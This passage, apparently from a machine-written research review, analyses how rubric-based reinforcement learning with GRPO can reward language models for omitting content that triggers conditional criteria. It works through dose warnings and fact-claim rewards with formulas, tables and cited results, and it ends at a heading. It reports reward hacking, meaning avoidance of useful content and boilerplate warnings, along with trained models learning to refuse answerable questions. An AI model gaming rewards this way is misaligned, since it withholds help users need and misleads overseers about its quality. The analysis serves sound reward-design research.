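# Grading rules that an AI answer triggers itself, and the incentive to leave content out

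## Rubric rewards and rules that the answer itself switches on

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks the result. A program can't check medical advice or other open-ended writing this way, so researchers increasingly grade it with a rubric, which is a list of statements about the answer. A second language model marks each statement as true or false.

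Some of these statements are conditional. For example, "If the answer gives a dose, it must include warnings" applies only to answers that contain a dose. A model trained against this rule can satisfy it by adding the warnings or by never giving a dose. Leaving out the dose makes a user who needed it worse off, yet the grade can be just as good and sometimes better. Which behavior training encourages depends on a few choices about how the reward is calculated, and those choices are easy to leave unstated.

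Researchers have seldom tested such rules directly. Most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as rewards for factual accuracy, medical rubrics, the errors of grading models, and safety rules. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric failures into nine kinds, including missing criteria, redundancy and "hackability". None of the nine is named for conditional criteria, which is a weak sign that they have had little attention.

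### How a rubric becomes a reward

The model being trained is the *policy*. It assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities. Each statement in the rubric is a *criterion*, weighted by its importance. A second model, the *judge*, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. An *aggregation* rule then combines the judge's verdicts into one number, the reward.

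The simplest aggregation is a weighted average, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied to questions in medicine and science. For each prompt a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers assigned these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the policy's answers, and the reward was

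$$r = \frac{\text{weight of the criteria the answer meets}}{\text{weight of all the criteria}}$$

An answer that meets an Essential and an Optional criterion but misses an Important one earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which did best overall in their tests. Unlike with a weighted sum, though, nobody can work out from a single rating how the judge treats a conditional criterion.

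Rubrics also list faults as *penalty criteria*, which have negative weights and describe things the answer should not do. Penalty criteria are scored in different ways. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer the full weight of every fault it avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, subtracts the weight of every fault the answer commits, divides by the sum of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by phrasing pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

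Much of the medical work uses HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, according to *TheraAgent* (2026).

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted sum of this sort behaves like a recall measure. It rewards listed content and mostly ignores whatever else the answer contains, so it generally encourages adding content. A conditional criterion works against that incentive at one point, because an answer that adds the dose also has to meet a new requirement.

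### How GRPO uses the reward

Most of the work on rubric rewards turns scores into training updates with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, set it out in full. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in their case, and the grader assigns each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

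$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To limit the size of the change, training caps how much any one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Gunjal et al. and Mahmoud et al. also use groups of 16.

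The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says an answer's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to the other answers to the same prompt. A poor answer becomes more likely if the others are poorer, and a group whose rewards are all equal provides no training signal. An answer that leaves out the dose therefore only has to score above the average of a group in which some of the other answers gave a dose and left out the warning.

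### Triggers in the request and triggers in the answer

A conditional criterion has two parts. The *trigger* is the content that makes the criterion apply, such as a stated dose. The *obligation* is what the answer must then do, such as give warnings. For training, it matters whether the trigger is in the prompt or in the answer.

In a *request-triggered rule*, the trigger is in the user's message or the setting, as in "If the user mentions a pregnancy, the answer must address it." The model cannot change what the user wrote, so it cannot prevent the rule from applying. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a similar rule. It scores reasoning about time only where the case has a meaningful temporal component, so a static description of a patient does not support such a score, however the model answers.

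A *response-triggered rule* is triggered by something in the answer, so the policy controls whether the rule applies. The dosage rule is an example. To tell the two kinds of rule apart, one can hold the prompt fixed, vary the answer, and see whether the rule can go from applying to not applying.

The distinction matters in GRPO because the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. A request-triggered rule applies to all 16 answers or to none, so they are all graded on the same requirements. A response-triggered rule may apply to only some of them, so an answer can gain an advantage just by triggering fewer requirements.

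A policy can respond to the dosage rule in four ways. It can give the dose with the warnings, which satisfies the rule; give the dose without them, which violates it; leave the dose out; or attach the warnings to every answer, whether or not it contains a dose. Leaving the dose out is *avoidance* when the dose would have been useful and the policy omits it because the answer scores higher without it. If the question doesn't call for a dose, omitting it is correct. One could detect avoidance by tracking the *trigger rate*, the share of answers to a given kind of prompt that contain the trigger, and checking whether it drops for prompts where users need a dose.

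### When leaving out the dose pays

Take a prompt on which a dose would help. Let the criteria other than the warning weigh $W$ in total. Stating the dose earns $v$ of that weight, and the rest of the answer earns $E$ whether or not the dose is there. The warning criterion weighs $w$, and an answer that gives a dose meets it with probability $p$. The expected reward for including the dose is then

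$$\frac{E + v + pw}{W + w}$$

The reward for omitting it depends on what the grader does with a criterion that nothing has triggered.

The grader may count the criterion as met. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, and in formal logic it is the correct reading: "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. It differs from the vacuous credit that *MetaRubric* (2026) describes, where a judge mistakenly awards points for required content that is missing. Under vacuous satisfaction the omitting answer earns $(E + w)/(W + w)$, and including the dose pays only if

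$$v > (1-p)\,w$$

The left side is what the dose earns on its own account, and the right side is the expected loss on the warning.

Instead the grader may drop the criterion, taking its weight out of the denominator as well. The omitting answer then earns $E/W$. Multiplying out the comparison gives the condition for including the dose:

$$v + pw > w\,\frac{E}{W}$$

If a grader finds no warning and marks the criterion as failed, an answer that omits the dose scores $E/(W + w)$. Including the dose is then the better choice whenever $v + pw$ is positive, which is practically always.

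All three conditions are special cases of one inequality. If the grader gives an untriggered criterion a fraction $c$ of its weight, including the dose is worthwhile when $v + pw > cw$. Counting the criterion as met sets $c$ to 1, and counting it as failed sets $c$ to 0. Dropping it has the same effect as setting $c$ to $E/W$, the rate at which the answer earns points elsewhere. So dropping the criterion favours including the dose more than counting it as met does, by an amount that depends on the rest of the answer.

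Suppose $W = 10$, $v = 2$, $E = 6$, $w = 4$ and $p = 0.4$. Including the dose earns $6 + 2 + 1.6 = 9.6$ points out of 14, or 0.69. Omitting it earns 10 out of 14 (0.71) if the grader counts the rule as met, 6 out of 10 (0.60) if the grader drops it, and 6 out of 14 (0.43) if the grader counts it as failed. Omitting the dose can therefore score slightly higher or much lower than including it, depending only on how the grader treats the rule. Including the dose earns more when $p$ is above the *break-even probability*, which is 0.5 if the grader counts the rule as met and 0.1 if the grader drops it.

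| What the grader does when there is no dose | Omit | Include, p = 0.4 | Include, p = 0.9 | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the rule as met | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Drops the rule | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| Counts the rule as failed | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | none |
| Applies a penalty of 4 for a dose without warnings | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.5 |

At $p = 0.9$, including the dose scores higher under every convention. Avoidance becomes a problem when the policy often fails the obligations that its content triggers, so a policy that reliably adds good warnings has no incentive to leave out the dose.

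When an untriggered rule counts as met, the break-even probability is $1 - v/w$, so a heavier warning criterion makes omission more attractive. A rubric author who doubles $w$ from 4 to 8 because warnings matter raises the break-even from 0.5 to 0.75. The same formula applies to the label weights of Gunjal and colleagues if someone writes the dosage rule as a Pitfall. The break-even is then about 0.22 if the dose is labelled Important and about 0.67 if it is labelled Optional. If no criterion credits the dose, $v$ is zero, and including the dose can at best match the score for leaving it out. This could easily happen to an author who pastes a general safety rule into thousands of rubrics without checking which of them reward the dose.

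Dropping an untriggered criterion from the score can also reward leaving content out, because the break-even probability for including it, $E/W - v/w$, rises with the quality of the rest of the answer. At $p = 0.2$, including the dose raises the score of a policy that earns 6 of 10 elsewhere from 0.60 to 0.63, but lowers the score of one that earns 8 of 10 from 0.80 to 0.77, because the stronger answer has more to lose from adding a criterion it will probably fail.

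This incentive follows from the reward formula, not from results with trained models. The argument also assumes that the judge is accurate, that the dose always earns its $v$, and that including the dose doesn't affect other criteria.

### What published graders do with an untriggered rule

Many grading prompts give the judge no way to record that a rule did not apply. Mahmoud and colleagues require a true-or-false verdict on every criterion, as does the prompt for the training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). When an answer gives no dose, the judge must still mark the dosage rule true or false. In formal logic, a rule whose condition is not met counts as true. But both prompts reserve "true" for answers that meet every requirement in the criterion, so a judge could easily count the missing warnings as a failure. In the worked example, the two readings differ by 4 points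 out of 14, or 0.29, far more than the gap of 0.03 between including the dose and omitting it. If the judge switches between readings from one answer to the next, part of the reward is noise.

The published prompt for Offline Criteria, one of the comparison methods in Ryu and colleagues' study, contains rules that the answer itself switches on. The method splits an answer into units of about a sentence and gives every criterion a scope and a test. The judge first decides whether a unit falls within the scope. A unit outside it is "never judged by that criterion" and is recorded with an empty list of failures, exactly like a unit that passed. In one example, a unit fails "unless the stated dose is standard, well-established dosing", and the judge must be able to confirm the value. A sentence with an unusual dose can therefore fail, while an answer with no dose satisfies the criterion vacuously.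 Ryu and colleagues combine the precision score with coverage of the original rubric, so leaving out the dose still lowers the score wherever that rubric asks for it. The prompt shows how the grading works, but not whether policies learned to drop doses.

*Autorubric* comes closest to offering the choice openly. Its judge can return a verdict of "cannot assess", and the user decides how to score it. The default skips the criterion and adjusts the denominator, which corresponds to dropping. Other settings treat the verdict as a failure or award partial credit, half in the published example. At half credit, an answer that omits the dose in the worked example gets 8 points out of 14, or 0.57, well below the 0.69 for an answer that includes it. However, Rao and Callison-Burch built the verdict for missing attachments and garbled text and tell the judge to use it rarely, so an untriggered rule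 would normally still get an ordinary verdict.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the applicable criteria in each dimension of quality. One answer met one of its seven applicable criteria and partly met three, so it earned 2.5/7 of the total, or 35.71 points. This is harmless if the patient's case fixes the number of applicable criteria. If the number depends on the answer, the scheme is the dropping rule with equal weights, and a model could raise its average by avoiding topics it handles badly. In three of the dimensions, missing content scores 0 and an error scores minus half of full credit. If every attempt earns either full credit or the error penalty, a model gains on average by trying to meet a criterion whenever its chance of being right exceeds one in three.

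### Why a penalty changes nothing

A natural repair is to replace the conditional with a 4-point penalty for giving a dose without warnings. The formula of Rao and Callison-Burch divides by positive weights only, so omission earns 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Including the dose earns $6 + 2 - 0.6 \times 4 = 5.6$ out of 10, or 0.56. Omission still scores higher under this stricter-sounding rule, and including the dose is again worthwhile only if $v > (1-p)w$.

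The two versions agree because they are logically equivalent. "If there is a dose, there are warnings" is false only when an answer gives a dose without warnings, which is also what the penalty describes. One version gives 4 points in every other case and the other takes away 4 points in this one, so compliance and violation differ by 4 points in both. The scores also match under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, which awards the full weight of an avoided fault. With a penalty of 4, it returns 0.71 for omission and 0.69 for inclusion, the same as when an untriggered rule counts as met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise records an avoided pitfall as 1, the same value as a satisfied criterion.

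The two versions have the same break-even point, and under GRPO they also produce the same update. For any one prompt, the counting-as-met reward equals the penalty reward times one constant plus another (here $10/14$ and $4/14$). Subtracting the group's mean removes the added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier, so the advantages are the same.

The match can break in *Autorubric* because its scores cannot fall below zero. Once an answer scores zero, further penalties have no effect. The match holds in a rubric that contains only penalties. The score then starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties the answer incurs, just as it would if the grader counted untriggered rules as met. A blank answer earns the maximum score under either method.

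### What happens inside a group of sixteen

GRPO uses the rewards of individual answers, so the expected reward for giving a dose hides the difference between answers with warnings and answers without. Suppose the grader counts untriggered rules as met, and six of the 16 answers leave out the dose, earning 10 points out of 14 each. Another four give the dose with the warnings and earn 12 each, and the remaining six give it without them and earn 8 each. The group's mean is 9.75.

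| Answer | Number | Points out of 14 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose with warnings | 4 | 12 | +1.44 |
| No dose | 6 | 10 | +0.16 |
| Dose without warnings | 6 | 8 | −1.12 |

The update reinforces compliance most strongly, so the policy does learn to add warnings. It also reinforces omission slightly. The ten answers that give a dose have a negative total, because the six violations outweigh the four successes. One update therefore makes doses rarer and makes warnings more common among the answers that give a dose.

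Whether the policy learns avoidance depends on whether $p$ rises faster than the trigger rate falls. If the policy can already write acceptable warnings but leaves them out, $p$ should climb past 0.5 within a modest number of updates, and from then on the reward favours including the dose. If the obligation requires knowledge the policy lacks, $p$ stays low and the trigger rate falls. If the grader had dropped the rule instead, the six answers that omitted the dose would have scored 0.60 against a group mean of 0.65, and the same update would have made omission less likely.

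### Cheap obligations and hard ones

A policy can satisfy some obligations with a fixed sentence. If the judge accepts "Consult a doctor before taking any medicine" as a warning, $p$ rises to nearly 1 and the policy gains little by leaving the dose out. Over-warning is then more likely than avoidance, because a policy that ends every answer with the stock sentence never has to work out whether a dose is present. Under counting as met, a needless warning on an answer without a dose doesn't change the reward, so the policy has no incentive to remove it.

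Counting an untriggered rule as failed makes this worse, even though it looks like the safest convention against omission. An answer can no longer escape the rule by leaving out the dose, but a judge that fails it for lacking a warning will probably pass it once a warning appears, even if there is still no dose. In the worked example, an irrelevant warning raises the score of an answer without a dose from 0.43 to 0.71.

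Mahmoud and colleagues note that boilerplate disclaimers can satisfy safety criteria that check for the presence of a caution. Other researchers already discourage such disclaimers in their prompts. *CARE* (2026) has a model improve its rubrics using a prompt that includes a sample criterion against "unsolicited moral disclaimers unrelated to the task", with safety caveats among the examples. In one of their grading prompts, Ryu and colleagues list disclaimers already made, and caveats that serve only to sound thorough, among the things an answer does not need. These prompts suggest that the researchers have encountered unnecessary warnings, but they are weak evidence of how often such warnings occur.

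A hard obligation is one like "adjust the dose for the patient's kidney function and name the interactions with their other medicines". A careful judge won't accept a stock sentence for this, and a small policy may get it right one time in five. If an untriggered rule counts as met, that rate is far below break-even with the weights of the worked example, so the reward favours leaving out the dose. The same grading convention can produce too many warnings in one rubric and too few doses in another, and the rubric's author has to estimate $p$ to know which to expect. When the estimate is low, it is better to rewrite the rule so that leaving the content out also lowers the score.

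### How omission removes its own cure

Avoidance is also hard to reverse, since GRPO can only compare answers that the policy writes. Suppose the trigger rate has fallen to 5%. The chance that a group of 16 answers contains no dose is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. If 40% of the answers that still give a dose include a warning, only 2% of all answers are compliant, and 72% of groups contain no compliant answer. When every answer in a group omits the dose, all 16 get the same verdict on the warning criterion. Under any of the grading conventions, the criterion then adds nothing to the differences in score between the answers, and the update carries no information about how to write a good warning.

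Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied this effect on tasks with checkable answers. As they put it, finite groups "can reinforce only the correct behavior they expose". They derive the probability that a group of $N$ answers produces an update and yet misses a rare kind of correct answer. Writing $\mu$ for the share of all answers that are correct and $\tau$ for the share that belongs to the rare kind, it is

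$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

If half of all answers are correct and 2% are of the rare correct kind, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures but misses the rare kind is 0.48 for groups of 2, 0.84 for groups of 8 and 0.52 for groups of 32. Very small groups often contain only successes or only failures, so the model learns nothing from them and the rare kind is not harmed. Large groups usually include the rare kind. The middle sizes, which limited computing budgets favour, do the most damage because they often lead to an update but have too few answers to reliably include the rare kind.

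When the rare kind of answer is missing, its probability can shrink even as the policy improves overall. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy over 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a fraction of them. A real model trained with groups of 8 instead of 2 showed a matching pattern. It succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts. The rewards were binary and there was no rubric, so this is only a close analogue of the dosage case. There too, an answer without a dose and an answer with a dose and warnings can both count as acceptable, and the one that the policy samples more often tends to crowd out the other.

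A rare answer that gives the dose with warnings can still make doses more common again. Ignoring all other differences between the answers, a lone dose with warnings among 15 omissions has an advantage of +3.87, far above any in the mixed group. But a lone dose without warnings has an advantage of −3.87, and at $p = 0.4$ it is more likely to be sampled. On balance, the few doses that the policy still produces will therefore make later ones rarer. The penalty for drifting from the reference model works against this decline, and learning from other prompts on which doses remain common can too.

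## A reward paid only when every claim is true

Rewards for factual accuracy have the same structure as the dosage rule. A judge picks out each *claim* in the answer, meaning a single checkable statement such as a date or a cause. The rule "If the answer makes a claim, the claim must have support" never applies to an answer without claims, and it applies 20 times to an answer with 20. A policy can therefore score well by getting its facts right or by stating fewer of them. These rewards are a close analogue of the dosage rule rather than a direct test of it, because they have no rubric and no separate conditional criterion. Researchers have measured the omission by counting claims before and after training.

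The clearest results come from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Peking University and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, wanted to reduce false statements in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's own MiMo-7B-RL-0530. Some of their long-form training questions came with a source text from a set of 2,000 long web pages. Others were open-ended rewrites of trivia questions, and only the judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, saw the supporting documents for these. Training ran for 140 steps with a variant of GRPO that leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model.

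### What the reward pays for

For long answers the reward was

$$r = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

The main term, $f_{\text{claim}}$, is 1 if the judge finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one unsupported claim out of 20 gets the same 0 as an answer with 20 unsupported claims. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty, meant to discourage thin answers, is 1 for an answer that only addresses the question, 0.5 for one that adds some relevant information, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one. After weighting, the density penalty lowers the reward by at most 0.2.

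In practice, a claim counts as true only if the reference documents support it. Under its prompt, the judge may not use world knowledge and must mark a sentence unsupported unless a clear excerpt backs it. A single correct fact that the documents omit therefore makes the whole answer fail. Sentences that need no source, such as opinions, greetings and disclaimers, are exempt. The judge must also assess whether the answer completed the user's request, but the published formula has no term for that.

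### Why shorter answers earn more

Suppose each claim has a probability $q$ of passing, independently of the others. An answer with $n$ claims then passes with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.9$, an answer with 20 claims passes 12% of the time and one with five claims passes 59% of the time. The density penalty is too small to close this gap of 0.47. Even if the short answer takes the full penalty and the long one takes none, the short answer's average reward is 0.39, against 0.12 for the long one.

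An answer with no claims does better still. A refusal such as "I don't have reliable information about this person" contains nothing that the judge can mark as unsupported, so by the wording of the prompt it should pass automatically, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Even with the full density penalty, it earns 0.8, which is more than the expected reward for any answer with three or more claims at $q = 0.9$. To match it, a 20-claim answer would need each claim to be 98.9% reliable.

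These calculations assume that all claims are equally risky, but a policy that can tell its solid claims from its doubtful ones can choose which to cut. An answer with 18 claims that are each 99% likely to be true and two that are each 50% likely passes 21% of the time. Cutting the two doubtful claims raises that to 83%. Cutting 13 of the solid ones too raises it only to 95%, and the full density penalty would more than cancel that gain. Training with the same formula can therefore lead to careful editing or general brevity, depending on how well the policy can identify its weak claims.

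Assuming that errors are independent also overstates the pressure to leave claims out. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 8.5 claims per answer on one test, and 83.6% of its claims were supported. If errors fell at random, about 22% of answers would have had none, but 47.1% had none. The errors evidently cluster in certain answers, so the model has much less reason to cut claims on questions where it is reliable.

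### What training did to the answers

Wang and colleagues measured the results on three benchmarks. FACTS Grounding contains questions about a document in the prompt, FActScore contains requests for biographies, and LongFact contains open-ended factual questions. The researchers used 100 questions from each of the last two, with no document. Both models reason in text before answering, and the researchers tried both grading only the final answer and having the judge also check a summary of the reasoning. The table gives the results for grading only the final answer.

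| Benchmark | Model | Answers with every claim correct | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Qwen3-4B | 47.1% → 82.4% | 8.5 → 4.5 |
| FACTS Grounding | MiMo | 35.0% → 82.3% | 14.2 → 6.2 |
| LongFact | Qwen3-4B | 38.0% → 74.7% | 22.6 → 11.2 |
| LongFact | MiMo | 32.0% → 43.0% | 23.3 → 15.9 |
| FActScore | Qwen3-4B | 5.0% → 44.0% | 16.6 → 5.2 |
| FActScore | MiMo | 1.0% → 21.2% | 19.7 → 9.6 |

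Accuracy rose and claim counts fell in all six rows. Checking a summary of the reasoning did not change that pattern, although Qwen3-4B then kept 8.0 claims on FActScore instead of 5.2. The FACTS Grounding gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-OSS-120B graded both the training and the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search graded the other two benchmarks, and accuracy rose there too.

The accuracy column also needs care because Wang and colleagues count a refusal with no claims as a correct answer. They read the outputs and found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the FActScore questions and MiMo about 20%. If none of Qwen3-4B's refusals contained claims, they account for roughly 30 of its 44 points, and only about one in five of the biographies it wrote was free of errors. For MiMo, refusals could account for nearly the whole 21.2%. Refusals also explain part of the fall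 in claims. Qwen3-4B's average of 5.2 claims rises to about 7.4 per biography when only the 70% of questions it answered are counted, which is still less than half the original 16.6.

FACTS Grounding's own rules are stricter. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, have judges check separately whether an answer deals with the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. In one of their examples, the evasive answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the document but useless to a reader who asked why revenue fell. This check lowered the leaderboard models' scores by only 1 to 5%, but nobody had trained those models against this metric. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the rule in the updated benchmark and warns that evasive answers can "hack" the score.

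The refusals have two possible causes. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the short questions in the training mix, where "I don't know" received a reward of 0.1, and say that this caution carried over to long answers. The long-form reward could also have produced the refusals directly, since it gives a refusal at least 0.8. In a separate experiment, the team included an explicit instruction to admit ignorance in half of the training prompts but none of the test prompts, and the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The learned refusals depended on the instruction, at least in that setup, so it would help to test the biographies with a prompt that doesn't invite a refusal.

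### Caution comes before correctness

Learning to state less is also quicker than learning to be right more often. Wang and colleagues tracked MiMo during training on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, where a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Until about step 40, the share of wrong answers fell steeply while accuracy barely moved. Accuracy climbed steadily only after the share of wrong answers had levelled off. When only the final answer was graded, wrong answers fell from 61.5% to 26.9% over training, and correct ones rose from 36.5% to 43.3%. The remainder, which should be almost entirely refusals, rose from 2% to about 30%.

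The model can already produce a refusal at the start of training, but it may be unable to produce a fact that it doesn't know. GRPO adds to this imbalance. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined groups of sampled answers to short factual questions. Among the mixed groups that included a refusal, the most common kind contained only refusals and wrong answers. Any refusal in such a group gets a positive advantage, and the size of its reward hardly affects that advantage. A lone refusal among 15 wrong answers gets +3.87 whether its reward is 0.1 or 0.01, the same advantage as the lone dose with warnings among 15 omissions.

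Gao and colleagues call the result an "abstention trap". When they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error, refusals rose quickly, accuracy fell, and the model often ended up refusing everything, at which point learning stops. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a refusal reward of only 0.05 led a search agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. MiMo and Qwen3-4B stopped well short of this, perhaps because they could already answer about a third of the trivia questions, and a correct answer in the group removes most of a refusal's advantage.

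That evidence all comes from short answers, but the same Peking University and Xiaomi team reported something similar for long ones a year later. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on a reward of 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentence and 0 for any other. In early runs, its answers became much shorter within a few steps. The team added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, which prevented the most extreme truncation, but the reward still encouraged leaving content out above that minimum length. The final model made 8.6 claims per answer, down from 19.4 before training.

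### Attempts to bring the detail back

Wang and colleagues regarded the loss of detail as reward hacking, meaning the model had found a way to score well without doing what they wanted. In 2025 they tried two replacements for the density penalty, and neither worked well.

One bonus compared each new answer with an answer from the original model. A judge, told to ignore accuracy, picked the more informative of the two, and the new answer earned 1 if it won. This did not meaningfully raise the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the judge was not ignoring accuracy. Under GRPO, the bonus also cancels out whenever every answer in a group beats the original, so it then gives no incentive to add detail.

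The other replacement rewarded quantity directly. It divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the original model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. This made answers longer late in training, but it produced the lowest accuracy of the methods on all three benchmarks. The ratio is the same whether the added claims are true or false. On a hard question where every answer in the group already contains an error, $f_{\text{claim}}$ is zero for all of them, so the update favours whichever answer makes the most claims. Much of the loss of accuracy probably came from these questions, since extra claims are least likely to be true there.

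The team also tried replacing the main term's all-or-nothing score with the share of claims that had support. In theory this should matter a great deal. If every claim is 90% reliable, the expected share is 0.9 for both five claims and 20, so a shorter answer has no advantage. The incentive to be brief returns only if the policy can pick out its safest claims, because an answer made of those alone scores close to 1. In the experiments, the softer reward gave slightly better accuracy per claim but little benefit for whole answers, especially on FActScore, and the researchers kept the strict version. The small difference suggests that the sharp drop from 1 to 0 was not the main problem. Under either reward, including a true claim adds almost nothing to the score, so its $v$ in the break-even formula is close to zero.

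Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a larger difference between strict and graded rewards, and in the opposite direction from what the arithmetic suggests. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with an all-or-nothing reward and another with VeriScore, which grades answers claim by claim. The original model scored 54.7 on AlpacaEval, a general test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers. The strict reward left the score nearly unchanged at 53.9, while VeriScore reduced it to 42.2. In the examples they show, the model trained on VeriScore had drifted towards vague, trivially true statements, so partial credit doesn't prevent empty answers if such statements earn it.

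### Were the missing claims true or false?

There is a good case that making fewer claims is not a fault. A model that invents half a biography ought to write a shorter one, because the user is better off without the invented half. On this view, fewer claims are the intended result, and calling this avoidance wrongly assumes that an answer with more claims is more useful.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for that reading. On biographies, their strict reward cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims that disappeared were false. Their setup differed from that of Wang and colleagues in ways that would protect true claims. The verifier failed an answer only if the retrieved documents contradicted it, so a correct fact that the documents didn't mention could pass. They also stopped training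 if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, and kept the penalty for drifting from the original model. When they weakened that penalty in a separate comparison, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers.

The figures from Wang and colleagues allow a similar calculation. Multiplying the number of claims per answer by the share judged correct gives the number of true claims per answer, and the rest are false or unsupported.

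| Benchmark | Model | True claims lost per answer | False claims lost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FACTS Grounding | MiMo | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| LongFact | Qwen3-4B | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | MiMo | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| FActScore | Qwen3-4B | 2.0 | 9.4 |
| FActScore | MiMo | 0.6 | 9.5 |

On the FActScore biographies, most of the lost claims were false, which agrees with Chen and colleagues. The version of Qwen3-4B trained with reasoning summaries even went from 4.8 to 6.1 true claims per answer, while its total number of claims halved. On the other two benchmarks, between 72% and 84% of the lost claims were true. The difference largely reflects how many claims were true before training. About 84% of Qwen3-4B's claims on FACTS Grounding were correct at that point, so if claims had been deleted at random, about 84% of the lost claims would have been true. The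 actual figure was 73%, only a little better than random deletion.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues counted correct claims on biographies, where most of what the original model wrote was false, so shorter answers lose little of value. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same strict reward on five benchmarks, using a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 59.7, down from 60.6, and Qwen3-8B scored 65.8, up from 65.6. If precision rose as it did for Chen and colleagues, a loss of supported claims must have cancelled the gain. A Llama model of similar size improved from 61.5 to 68.1, so the effect varies between models.

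The benign reading is hardest to defend on FACTS Grounding, where the document is in the prompt. The model doesn't need to recall obscure facts, and it could have checked any claim it dropped. The lost true claims could still be padding, and counts alone can't settle that. The 2026 paper comes closer to settling it. It used language models to list the points that a good answer to each question should cover, then scored answers from 0 to 1, mostly on the required points. After training on the strict reward, Qwen3-4B's score on FACTS Grounding fell from 0.65 to 0.46 according to one judge and from 0.56 to 0.40 according to another. The Llama model's score fell by similar amounts. So the questions called for some of the missing content.

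Results vary more on other benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's coverage on LongFact did not fall, while the Llama model's dropped from 0.23 to 0.14 according to the first judge. On biographies without a reference text, every trained version of Qwen3-4B lost most of its coverage, including one rewarded for coverage alone, so the strict reward can't explain that loss. That benchmark also lowers the paper's reported average, so FACTS Grounding is a better guide than the average.

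Properly separating lost true claims from lost false ones would require a claim-by-claim comparison. An evaluator would sample several answers per question from the original model, label each claim as true or false and as needed or not, and record which claims survive in the trained model's answers. Repeated samples help show which claims the original model was confident in. A true claim that appears in only one answer out of eight may have been a lucky guess, which a cautious model should drop, while one that appears in all eight was held with confidence. For each needed claim that disappeared, the evaluator would then ask the trained model about it directly. If the model answers correctly, it still had the fact and left it out. The evaluator could also ask the original model for answers of the same reduced length, to see whether training with the reward leads to any better cuts than a plain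 request to be brief.

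## Rewards that also pay for detail, and an attempt to reproduce them

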